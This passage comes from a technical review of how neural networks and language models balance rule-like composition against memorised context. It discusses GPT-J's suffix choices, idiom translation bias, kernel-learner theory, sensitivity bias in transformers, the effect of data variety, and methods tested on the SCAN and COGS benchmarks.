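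All the simple models agreed with GPT-J on nearly every adjective ending in "-able" or "-ish". The table shows how often they agreed with GPT-J on the other two kinds of adjective, and how often each model agreed with the majority choice of 22 English speakers.

| Model | GPT-J, "-ive" | GPT-J, "-ous" | People, "-ive" | People, "-ous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, counting words | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
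| Rules, counting occurrences | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |
| Analogy, counting words | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
| Analogy, counting occurrences | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | – | – | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 44% | 40% |

The analogy model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J best. For "-ive", however, its lead over the rule model that counts occurrences was not statistically significant, and it disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten adjectives.

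Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J's confidence was higher for nouns that were common in its training text, even when the adjective nearly always takes the same suffix. They argue that if GPT-J formed these nouns by rule, their frequency wouldn't affect its confidence. The finding counts against theories in which speakers never store regular words, but it is compatible with O'Donnell's theory, which lets learners store both a common word and its pattern. The results show that GPT-J has stored many individual words, but it may also use rules.

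With derived words, language models depend more than people do on how often particular words occurred in their training data, and less on the general pattern. People's choices fitted the analogy model that counts each word once, whereas GPT-J's fitted the one that counts every occurrence. GPT-4 did no better than chance at predicting people's choices for "-ive" and "-ous". People also find rare words such as "precancellation" more familiar if they can recognise the parts, but GPT-J gave such words no comparable advantage.

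### A bias or poor judgement?

A system that misreads idioms may lean toward one reading, or it may be bad at telling figurative uses from literal ones. Psychologists separate these two faults with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of figurative uses that a system treats as figurative, and F the share of literal uses that it treats as figurative. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

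where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the system distinguishes the two uses. It is 0 for a system that can't tell them apart and 3.3 for one that gets 95% of each right. The second, c, measures the lean. It is positive for a system that favours literal readings and negative for one that favours figurative readings.

A rough calculation from the published scores counts paraphrasing by the Dutch translation system as treating a phrase as figurative. For the two language models, the calculation uses the scores for high-resource languages and assumes that every wrong answer about a literal use was figurative.

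| System | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Dutch translation, 2022 | 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 60% | 2.0 | −1.2 |

The tasks and languages differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But none of the systems distinguishes idiomatic from literal uses well. The older system treated too many idioms as ordinary phrases, while the newer ones have an about equally strong bias in the opposite direction.

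Individual networks do lean toward context or toward rules on a given task, but networks in general have no single bias. The more general fault is that they apply rules where they should not and fail to apply them where they should. The English–Dutch networks made both errors at once, and the German plural network used a common ending where people would have extended a rarer one. Pushing a network toward rules in every case would not fix this. Dankers, Lucas and Titov warned in 2022 that methods for making translation more compositional might worsen the translation of idioms, and recommended testing any such method on idioms as well.

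## What in a network's design and training sets the balance?

The English–Dutch networks translated idioms word for word, yet also changed their translations of ordinary phrases for no good reason. These errors are opposites, but both can arise from how far a learner treats a combination as more than its parts.

### A learner with one setting

In a toy example, far simpler than any network in use, each item is a or b followed by x or y, and its meaning is a number. The learner knows that ax = 2, ay = 0 and bx = 0, and has to guess by. If each part always adds the same amount, by is −2, because replacing a with b lowers the value by 2 next to x and so should also lower it by 2 next to y.

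The learner is a kernel model, meaning its output for a new item depends on how similar that item is to the items it was trained on. Here, the similarity of two pairs is the number of parts they share, plus a bonus c if the pairs are identical. So ax has a similarity of 2 + c to itself, 1 to ay and 0 to by.

1. The learner gives each training item a weight. To predict an item's value, it multiplies each weight by the similarity of that training item to the new one, and adds up the results.
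2. The weights have to reproduce the training values. For ax, this means (2 + c)w(ax) + w(ay) + w(bx) = 2. For ay, it means w(ax) + (2 + c)w(ay) = 0, and the equation for bx has the same form.
3. Solving these equations gives w(ay) = w(bx) = −2/((2 + c)² − 2).
4. The pair by shares one part with ay, one with bx and none with ax. The prediction is therefore w(ay) + w(bx), or 4/(2 − (2 + c)²).

With c = 0, the learner gives the systematic answer, −2. As c grows, its answer moves toward 0 because it attributes more of the value of ax to that specific pair. When c = 1, for example, it attributes 0.86 to the pair and only 1.14 to a and x together.

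Setting c to 0 stops looking like the best choice when the learner meets an exception. Suppose the pair by turns out to be +2. If only the parts matter, ax + by must equal ay + bx, since both sums contain each part once. But ax + by is 2 + 2 = 4 and ay + bx is 0 + 0 = 0, so no values for the parts fit all four pairs. The learner minimises its squared error by answering 1 for every pair, which gets the exception wrong and also loses the three pairs it knew.

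Any c above 0 lets the learner store all four values, but a small c makes this slow. If the learner adjusts its predictions gradually, as neural networks do, it learns the parts' contributions at a rate proportional to 2 + c and anything specific to the pairs at a rate proportional to c.

| c | Guess for by | Can it store by = +2? | Time to learn exceptions, compared with parts |
|---|---|---|---|
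| 0 | −2 | No | – |
| 0.1 | −1.66 | Yes | 21 times as long |
| 1 | −0.57 | Yes | 3 times as long |
| 2 | −0.29 | Yes | Twice as long |

No value of c allows both full generalisation and exceptions. A learner with c = 0.1 underestimates the effect of the parts in new pairs, and for a long time it also applies the rule to exceptions, much as the networks of Hupkes and colleagues did early in training.

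### What such learners can represent

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out the general theory using kernel models in which the similarity of two items depends only on how many parts they share. They proved that such a model can respond to a new item only by adding up values for the parts, and combinations of parts, that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

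For a new pair, the learner then has only the values of the two parts, so it can solve some problems but not others that look similar. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, it can work out that A is taller than C by giving each item a height and subtracting. It can't work out in this way whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. The learner has to answer yes for A with C and for D with F, but no for A with F and for D with C. No values for the separate items can produce this pattern, which is the one the learner with c = 0 failed on.

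A learner can make more use of context when items have three parts. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a cue determines which of two features decides an item's category. The learner can solve this by giving a value to each combination of cue and feature, and setting that value to zero when the cue makes the feature irrelevant. It doesn't need to have seen the two features together. By the same reasoning, it could learn that "dates" means one thing near "dish" and another near "wedding", and use this in new sentences. But it could not work out what "dates" means near a word if it had never seen the two together.

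A network's design affects how much it relies on combinations of parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated this effect for networks with random weights, in which training adjusts only the final stage. The first layer receives the parts separately, and each later layer mixes them. In a very deep network of a common type, only the whole combination remains, and the network becomes a lookup table. The nonlinearity (the simple function that each unit applies to its input) also affects how much the network relies on combinations.

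Initial weights determine how far this theory applies. Lippl and Stachenfeld explain that earlier work found that networks behave like kernel models if they are very wide or start with large weights, because training then hardly changes their internal representations. Networks that are narrower or start with small weights develop new representations as they learn, so training may be able to change the balance set by their design.

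### Memorisation leak and shortcuts

A learner may not learn the right rule even when it can represent it. Kernel models trained in the usual way find the solution with the smallest weights overall, which generally spreads the weight across all the available features. If some of those features represent whole combinations, they absorb part of what the model should have learnt about the parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

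They derived its size for tasks in which the answer is the sum of two hidden numbers. The learner's answers to new pairs are too small by a constant factor m. In the notation of the example above, their formula becomes

m = p / (p + c)

where p is the number of partners with which each part occurred in training. (The formula assumes that the hidden numbers average zero. Those in the example don't, so its guesses shrink by a different factor.) With c = 0.5 and one partner, a learner that should answer 7 answers 4.67. With c = 1, the learner gets half of the right answer after one partner, two-thirds after two and 90% after nine. A variety of partners can thus make up for a strong tendency to memorise, but it never removes the leak completely.

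A different failure comes from the training data. In the task with the cue, each feature had six values, three for each category. The hardest version left out every item in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1, so the cue alone predicted the category of two-thirds of the training items. Some learners relied on the cue and memorised the remaining third, a shortcut that is always wrong on the missing items. These learners gave context too much influence because it usually happened to predict the right answer in training.

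Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, using pictures that combined images from different categories. As predicted, the networks' sums for new combinations were too close to zero, and this error was mostly smaller when training had covered more combinations. Placing two digits closer together made the convolutional networks encode them more as a unit, which moved the sums even closer to zero. This had only a subtle effect on vision transformers. On the hardest version of the task with the cue, all three types of network did worse than chance.

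Those are good results for a theory of much simpler learners, but they concern images and a few categories. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave very large systems such as language models to future work. The theory explains how both errors can arise in a network, but it doesn't show how much of either error in language models has this cause.

### A preference for low sensitivity

Another line of research asks which functions transformers learn most easily. It mostly uses strings of 0s and 1s, and a measure called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of positions where changing a single symbol changes the output:

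s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with symbol i changed)

Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length.

| Function | Output | Three symbols | n symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The first symbol | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | The more common symbol | 1.5 | Grows like √n |
| Parity | Whether the number of 1s is even | 3 | n |

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time. They first tested both with random weights, before any training. When they drew the weights from a wide range, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers had somewhat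 less.

Untrained networks matter because they show where learning starts. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training finds roughly the same functions as drawing random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data. Of the functions that fit, this random search favours those that random weights produce most often. If ordinary training does the same, the distribution of initial weights is itself an inductive bias.

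Their results after training fit this idea. They trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 symbols with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers learnt much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. A preference for less sensitive functions can be useful. When the correct label depended on only a few of the symbols and 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers still generalised almost perfectly, whereas LSTMs learnt the errors and generalised poorly.

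According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), when inputs contain errors, the best way to predict labels from them often has lower sensitivity than the true function. A transformer trained on such inputs therefore tends to miss the true function even when the data would be enough to find it. LSTMs also miss it, but because they overfit.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the preference for less sensitive functions to the transformer's design. A transformer can compute parity in principle, but they proved that, for long inputs, even a tiny change to the weights that do so produces a very different and usually much less sensitive function. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to find those weights or keep them. The problem disappears if the network can write down intermediate steps.

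Average sensitivity does not explain everything, however. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied how sensitivity varies from string to string. They proved that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with some low-sensitivity strings. "Majority" has many strings where no single change affects the answer, but "first" has none, because changing the first symbol always changes the answer. Their theory therefore implies that transformers can't learn "first" for arbitrarily long inputs, despite its low average sensitivity. Transformers do learn it well at the lengths researchers have tested. In the paper's experiments, the skew toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

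An experiment by Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on four strings of nine letters, such as "aaaabaaaa", with the answer "b". Choosing the middle letter, the fifth letter or the rarer letter would always give the right answer, so only new strings could show which rule a network had learned. Out of 100 transformers with different initial weights, 79 consistently chose the rarer letter, while 84 of 100 convolutional networks consistently chose the fifth. On strings of nine letters, the rarer-letter rule has an average sensitivity of about 2.5, compared with 1 for the other two. The transformers thus tended to prefer the rule that is more sensitive on average but, like "majority", has many strings where changing any single letter leaves the answer the same.

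### Is low sensitivity the same as systematicity?

A preference for low sensitivity makes a network's output depend on fewer things, but it can work against the systematicity that Goodwin and colleagues wanted. Parity is perfectly systematic, since each 1 reverses the answer whatever the other symbols are, much as "not" reverses the truth of a sentence. But it is hard for transformers because the answer depends on every symbol.

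The four pairs illustrate the difference. Hahn and Rofin extend sensitivity to numerical outputs by squaring each change. By this measure, the least sensitive guess for *by* is 0, while the systematic answer, −2, and the exception, +2, are equally sensitive. A learner that only minimised sensitivity would favour ignoring a word over giving it a constant effect.

Still, the preference limits some kinds of context dependence. Hahn and Rofin point out that any function of a string is a sum of contributions from single symbols and from groups acting jointly, and that larger groups make the function more sensitive for the same amount of variation in its output. Transformers should therefore have difficulty learning a language in which a word's meaning depends on ten others at once. They should have little trouble with "dates", because one nearby clue can settle its meaning. They should have as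 little trouble with a language in which "all" changed its meaning next to certain nouns, so the preference doesn't favour a fixed meaning for "all" any more than for "dates".

Low sensitivity may also have contributed to the failures that Goodwin and colleagues reported. "All blickets wug" contradicts "some blickets don't wug", but changing nearly any word would remove the contradiction, whereas two independent sentences often stay independent when a word changes. Their networks did worst on contradictions and best on independence. None of those networks was a transformer, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

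### Variety matters more than quantity

A network's behaviour can depend more on its training data than on its design. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) showed this with the 2020 dataset that withheld "hedgehog" as an object. In a harder test from the same dataset, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appear in training only as objects, and the network must then translate sentences that use them as subjects into logical formulas. Transformers trained on the original dataset fail almost completely. Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers can handle familiar words in new positions, but not familiar structures.

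Moisio and colleagues suspected that the data caused the problem, because the dataset had about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase. They added other kinds of noun phrase, but still never showed the network a phrase like "a cat on a mat" as a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it, and accuracy is the average over 12 networks.

| Training sentences | Accuracy |
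|---|---|
| Original kinds, with 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The extra sentences of the original kinds made no difference (accuracy had been 2.1% without them), so the amount of data can't explain the improvement. The new tenses added no new kinds of noun phrase, and their gain was small compared with the variation between networks. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" helped more once they appeared as both subjects and objects. This fits the idea of an overhypothesis, since a network that has seen many kinds of phrase in both positions has evidence that any noun phrase can go in either.

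Moisio and colleagues then built 120 versions of a simpler dataset, in which the network translates instructions such as "jump opposite right" into sequences of actions. They separately varied the number of verbs, verb phrases and larger structures. In all three cases, accuracy on a new item rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as the number of other items of the same type grew. Structures were no harder than words when both were equally varied.

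Some kinds of variety in the training data could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in training, accuracy on a new verb was 93%, but it fell to 76% when the researchers also added 90 kinds of verb phrase. The dataset stayed the same size, so the network saw fewer examples of each item. With only ten extra verbs, adding the same kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy from 3% to 14%.

Wilson and Frank also found that generalisation depended on the training data. All the designs they tested could apply a familiar function to a familiar word in a new combination, but only if the word had occurred with other functions during training. The networks did not generalise consistently to words that had occurred only in isolation.

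The pattern extends beyond text. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that a greater variety of concepts helped networks recognise new combinations, but more images of the same combinations were not enough. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated learner's success on commands it had never practised fell from 85.1% to 29% when it knew fewer words. This is weaker evidence because the learner also practised fewer commands when it knew fewer words. It always practised a third of the possible commands, which was 60 with six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but only 16 with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns.

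### The coverage principle

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) determined exactly how much variety a network needs if it relies only on substituting fragments that have behaved alike. They later revised the paper as *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

Suppose that whenever a learner has seen the same question about Ann's employer and Bob's employer, the answers have matched. It can then treat the two phrases as interchangeable, so if it knows when Ann's employer was founded, it can say when Bob's was. Chang and colleagues call two such fragments functionally equivalent, and use k for the number of shared contexts a learner requires as evidence. A training set's coverage is the set of inputs the learner can reach from a training example through such substitutions. According to the coverage principle, a learner with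 no other strategy can't generalise reliably beyond this set.

They tested it on artificial tasks in which two symbols determine a hidden intermediate result (the employer, in the example), which then determines the answer together with a third symbol. The links were random, so the network had no other regularity to exploit. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test item if one shared context counted as evidence. But a small transformer trained on 10,000 examples learnt items with more shared contexts much sooner, and items with few still lagged behind after long training. It never did better than chance on items outside the coverage.

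Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n symbols, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The data a learner needs grows as a power of vocabulary size. The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as the learner needs more. In experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary multiplied the necessary data by almost five. Making the network about 20 times larger, from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did not change the exponent. Training networks to write down the intermediate result helped, especially in longer chains.

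One of their results is directly relevant to contextual conditioning. They changed the task so that the second symbol affected the answer twice, once through the intermediate result and once directly. Similarly, in "Mary put her coat on", "Mary" identifies both who acted and whose coat it was. In the changed task, two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share the second symbol. As predicted, the transformer formed a separate representation of each intermediate result for each value of the second symbol, even after it had reached 96% accuracy through very long training on nearly every combination. A larger network did no better, and writing down the intermediate result only partly solved the problem.

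This is the clearest known case of training data making a network's representations depend on context when they don't need to. It also suggests why a network might treat "all" differently with different nouns. If the noun affects the answer in several ways, the data may never show that "all" itself contributes the same thing each time. Chang and colleagues argue that a pure pattern matcher also can't learn that "not" reverses every statement, because no finite set of examples covers every statement.

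Real languages have many regularities that these tasks deliberately lacked, and a network may use them to generalise beyond its coverage. Chang and colleagues mention that it might learn general properties of an operation or reuse one operation in several places. The principle therefore limits one strategy, not neural networks in general. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines new combinations of whole operations instead of data, and finds that success also depends on whether a new sequence of operations amounts to the same overall function as a familiar one.

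### Rules from weights, examples from context

A language model can learn from training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its input, which leave the weights unchanged. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that models can generalise differently depending on which way they learn.

Their test has the same form as the four pairs. The network learns that AX and AW belong to one category and BW to another, then has to classify BX. The simplest rule uses only the first feature, so it puts BX with BW. But a learner that compares whole items can't choose a category, because BX is equally similar to AX and BW. A kernel learner with c = 0 would follow the rule, and one with a very large c would be undecided.

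Small transformers trained on artificial data followed the rule completely when the three combinations were in their training data. When the same combinations appeared as examples in the input instead, the networks were equally likely to choose either category. The same design can therefore fall at either extreme of the balance between rules and examples, depending on whether it gets the information from training or from the input.

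Language models behaved differently when Chan and colleagues gave them descriptions with a colour and a shape, labelled with nonsense words. Given examples in its input, a model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion hardly at all. Adding layers to the small transformers made no difference, but training them on problems that required a rule made them follow rules from context too. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary text also encourages this, because so much of language follows rules, but only in large models. They could not test how the language models generalised from their weights, because that would have required retraining the models on controlled data.

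A model can follow a simple rule without generalising widely. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same information either in the input or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the input. Fine-tuned models often failed to draw simple inferences, such as reversing a relation, although they sometimes succeeded when the information was part of a larger body of knowledge. By contrast, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models learnt artificial languages better through fine-tuning, at least when the test strings resembled the training strings.

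These findings are compatible. Fine-tuning seems better for absorbing a pattern from many similar examples, and context better for using a few facts in new ways. The advantage of context in large models probably comes from their earlier training, since the small transformers lacked it. The training objective also matters. Futrell and Mahowald describe a case in which networks trained to turn statements into questions relied on word order, while networks trained on the same data with a more realistic objective used sentence structure.

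### Modules and size

A modular network has separate parts for separate jobs, which ought to keep one word from interfering with another. Lippl and Stachenfeld explain that if the designer forces a network to add up one value for each part, it is certain to generalise to new combinations but can learn very few tasks. Such a network is the learner with c = 0. Without such constraints, modules often fail to specialise.

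Partial constraints may do better. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested image networks divided into modules so that training on one attribute, such as colour, would not disturb what the network had learnt about others. Their average accuracy on new combinations was about 23% higher than that of undivided networks. However, colour and shape are independent in such images, and a network learning a language with idioms would also need some way for its modules to interact.

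Model size has had mixed effects. It changed neither how much data models needed nor their dependence on context in the artificial tasks of Chang and colleagues, but it made language models follow rules more when they learnt from context. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports similarly mixed results from 2022 work on translating sentences into formal queries. After fine-tuning, larger models did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. They improved when they learnt from examples in their input, although smaller fine-tuned models still did better. More training data reduced errors on a task of this kind in *-CFQ* (2020), but new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set.

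These models are small or old by current standards, and larger models usually also train on more text and more varied text. Few experiments have separated the effects of model size from those of training data. When researchers have held the kind of data fixed, adding parameters has done little to make networks more systematic. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from the variety of the training text.

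## Can the balance be changed through architecture, data or training objective?

Researchers have tried to make networks more systematic by changing their architecture, training data or training objective. They have mostly measured success with two tests, SCAN and COGS, which withhold certain combinations of familiar words from the training data.

### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, the set of commands and actions that Moisio and colleagues varied. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. In the "jump" test, the network sees "jump" only by itself during training and then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Another test does the same with "turn left". A third test trains the network on short commands and tests it on longer ones.

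COGS, the dataset whose training sentences never had "hedgehog" as an object or phrases like "a cat on a mat" as subjects, is closer to English. Kim and Linzen (2020) had networks translate its sentences into formulas such as cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), meaning that there is a cat and it smiled. The test covers 21 kinds of gap in the training data, 18 with a familiar word in a new role and 3 with new structures. Networks trained from scratch got 96% to 99% of sentences right when the test resembled the training data, but 16% to 35% when it covered the gaps. Making the transformer five times larger did not help.

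*ReCOGS* (2023) argues that the format of the formulas causes some of this difficulty. Moisio and colleagues describe one of its experiments, which added filler words such as "um" to the training sentences and moved some phrases to the front. This raised accuracy on sentences with subjects like "a cat on a mat" from 0% to 20.5%.

In the more recent *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The models got 81% and 82% on COGS, 69% and 78% on SCAN's "turn left" test, and only 12% and 18% on longer commands. These models are well behind the strongest current ones. The COGS averages are also weak evidence of how well the models handle new structures, because a model that solved all eighteen kinds of word-level gap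 and none of the structural ones would score 85.7%.

Neither test shows whether a system handles exceptions. Kim and Linzen point out that people also learn not to say "Emma donated the museum the book", but COGS includes only verbs that allow this pattern. A system that applied every rule everywhere could therefore get a perfect score.

### Separating word meaning from word order

One way to make a network more systematic is to build it so that context can't alter a word's vector. Russin, Jo and colleagues did this in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), using a recurrent network that represents each word twice.

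1. The first vector, mⱼ, represents the meaning of word j. It depends only on the word, so it is the same in every sentence.
2. The second vector, hⱼ, represents the word's place in the sentence. The network computes it from the words before and after word j, leaving out the word itself.
3. Before each action i, the network computes an attention weight αᵢⱼ for each word by comparing its current state with hⱼ.
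4. It chooses the action using only the weighted average of the meaning vectors, dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼmⱼ.

In "jump twice", the second vector for "jump" records only that something comes before "twice", so it is identical to the one for "walk" in "walk twice". The network can therefore attend to "jump" for two actions, as it learnt to do with "walk", and the first vector supplies JUMP. The separation isn't complete, because the second vector for "twice" still depends on the word before it.

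Over 25 training runs, the new network averaged 78.4% on the "jump" test, with a median of 91.0%. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. An ordinary recurrent network with attention scored 12.5%. The new network also scored 99.9% on "turn left", but only 15.2% on longer commands, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 18.1%.

Russin and colleagues then loosened the separation in two ways. When they let neighbouring words influence the meaning vectors, average accuracy on "jump" fell to 42.3%. When they left those vectors alone but let information about word order directly influence the choice of action, average accuracy was 88.7%. The network apparently needed access to a constant meaning for each word, but it did not need to rely only on that meaning.

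A network can translate homonyms even if each word has a constant vector. Suppose a translation network of this kind has to translate "dates" into Dutch, as either "dadels" (the fruit) or "data" (calendar dates). The vector for "dates" gives both translations a score of 4. The vector for "wedding" gives 2 to "data" and 4 to "bruiloft", the Dutch for wedding. If the network puts 80% of its attention on "dates" and 20% on "wedding", "dadels" scores 3.2, "data" 3.6 and "bruiloft" 0.8. The context makes the network choose "data" without changing the vector for "dates". SCAN has no homonyms, so the experiments don't show whether the network would learn to do this.

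The design did less well on questions written by people. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, tested it on GeoQuery, where a system has to turn questions about American geography into database queries. It got 77.5% right on an ordinary test, compared with 92.9% for T5, a transformer pretrained on a lot of text. When the test queries combined familiar functions in new ways, it got none right, whereas T5 got 54.3%. Yet T5 had scored only 62.0% on SCAN's "turn left" test. Pretraining probably explains much of T5's advantage on GeoQuery, but the comparison shows that success on SCAN doesn't guarantee success on questions written by people.

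### Hiding the words themselves

A more radical design hides the individual items from the later stages of the network, which receive only the relations between them. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review several networks of this type. One of them compares every pair of items by taking the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

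Rᵢⱼ = ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)⟩

Here φ(x) is the vector for item x. Suppose every vector has length 1 and vectors for different items are at right angles. The sequence "dax fep dax" then gives a grid with the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). "Blicket wug blicket" gives the same grid, so whatever the network has learnt about the first sequence also applies to the second.

In one experiment, networks had to learn patterns like this from pictures of objects. When they were trained on only five of the 100 objects and tested on the other 95, a network with a relational bottleneck still did well, but the other designs, including a transformer, did not. Webb and colleagues add that similar networks without the bottleneck needed about ten times as much training to learn relational tasks.

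This might have helped the networks of Goodwin and colleagues to recognise that two sentences were both about blickets, but it would have hidden which quantifiers the sentences used. "All blickets wug" rules out "no blickets wug" and entails "some blickets wug". In both pairs, the nouns and verbs match and the quantifiers differ, so a network given only which words matched would have to give the same answer for both. Learnt similarities can be graded, which might let the network distinguish "no" from "some", but only by passing on some information about individual words.

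A language learner might do better with a partial bottleneck that hid nouns and verbs but left closed-class words visible. This would help with inferences about blickets, although somebody would have to decide which words to hide. It would make "dates" harder to interpret, because it would hide the nouns that determine its meaning.

### Penalising a word for changing

The training objective can also favour constant meanings. The simplest version adds a penalty whenever the same word has different vectors in different contexts:

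L = L_task + λ · E‖h(w, c) − h(w, c′)‖²

L_task is the ordinary training error, h(w, c) is the vector for word w in context c, E is the average over words and pairs of contexts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty needn't conflict with the task for a word like "all", whose meaning doesn't vary, but it must for a homonym, whose meaning depends on the context.

To see how, suppose that a word's vector is a single number. The task is easiest if "date" is 0 when it means the fruit and 8 when it means a day, and the error grows with the square of the distance from these values. If the day sense is three times as common, the training objective is lowest at these values:

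| Strength of the penalty, λ | Fruit sense | Day sense | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Very large | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2λ, and the rarer sense moves three times as far as the common one. A strong penalty would therefore make the network treat dates in a recipe much like dates in a calendar. A real network could avoid this, for example by storing the difference in the vectors of neighbouring words or in a layer that the penalty doesn't cover.

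An and Du tested a related penalty, which they call homomorphism error. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure, as in Montague's equation for compositionality. In their general definition, it should be possible to predict the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts:

HE = E‖Φ(m(e)) − ⋆ₘ(Φ(e))‖²

Φ gives the network's vector for an expression, e is an expression such as "jump", and m is a modifier such as "twice". The operator ⋆ₘ is a small network that learns how m changes the vector of the expression it modifies.

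This requires local composition, but a word's meaning can still vary between phrases. The operator for "sweet" could select the fruit sense of "date", while the operator for "early" selected the day sense. The model could therefore still interpret a homonym correctly if the deciding word was in the same phrase. If that word was elsewhere in the sentence, the penalty would discourage it from influencing the phrase's vector.

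An and Du trained four-layer transformers on a language similar to SCAN, inserting meaningless words such as "foo" at random. Adding the penalty in two of the layers reduced homomorphism error and produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy on longer commands (p = 0.023). In their earlier experiments without the penalty, accuracy ranged from about 42% with the most noise to 47% with none.

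Their method has a serious flaw. In practice, they defined the target vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and gave the operator those same two vectors. An operator that simply took the average would have no error, whatever the words meant. A lower error may therefore indicate only that the operator's output was closer to the average, perhaps because the vectors were smaller. Their description suggests that the same problem affects the link they found between this error and generalisation. The improvement in accuracy may be real, but the results are weak evidence that more consistent meanings caused it.

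### Rewarding whole answers

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting each symbol of the correct answer. Fu and Liu added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers. For each input, the model generates eight answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This helps explain why the method worked only after ordinary fine-tuning.

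| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |

The gains from the extra stage were modest. It made little difference when the models could make many attempts at each problem, so it seems mostly to have moved correct answers up the ranking. It also reduced the models' tendency to repeat patterns that were common in training. Unlike a penalty for inconsistency, this objective does not inherently favour rules. If the training data contained idioms, it would reward the idiomatic reading of an idiom and the literal reading of an ordinary phrase.

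### Swapping words and mining templates

Another option is to change the training data. GECA, a method from 2020, finds fragments of one or two words that occur in the same surroundings, then substitutes one for another elsewhere to make new examples. In SCAN, "walk" and "jump" both occur by themselves, so GECA can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice". Shaw and colleagues list its accuracy on the "jump" test as 87%, while *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reports that every run succeeded.

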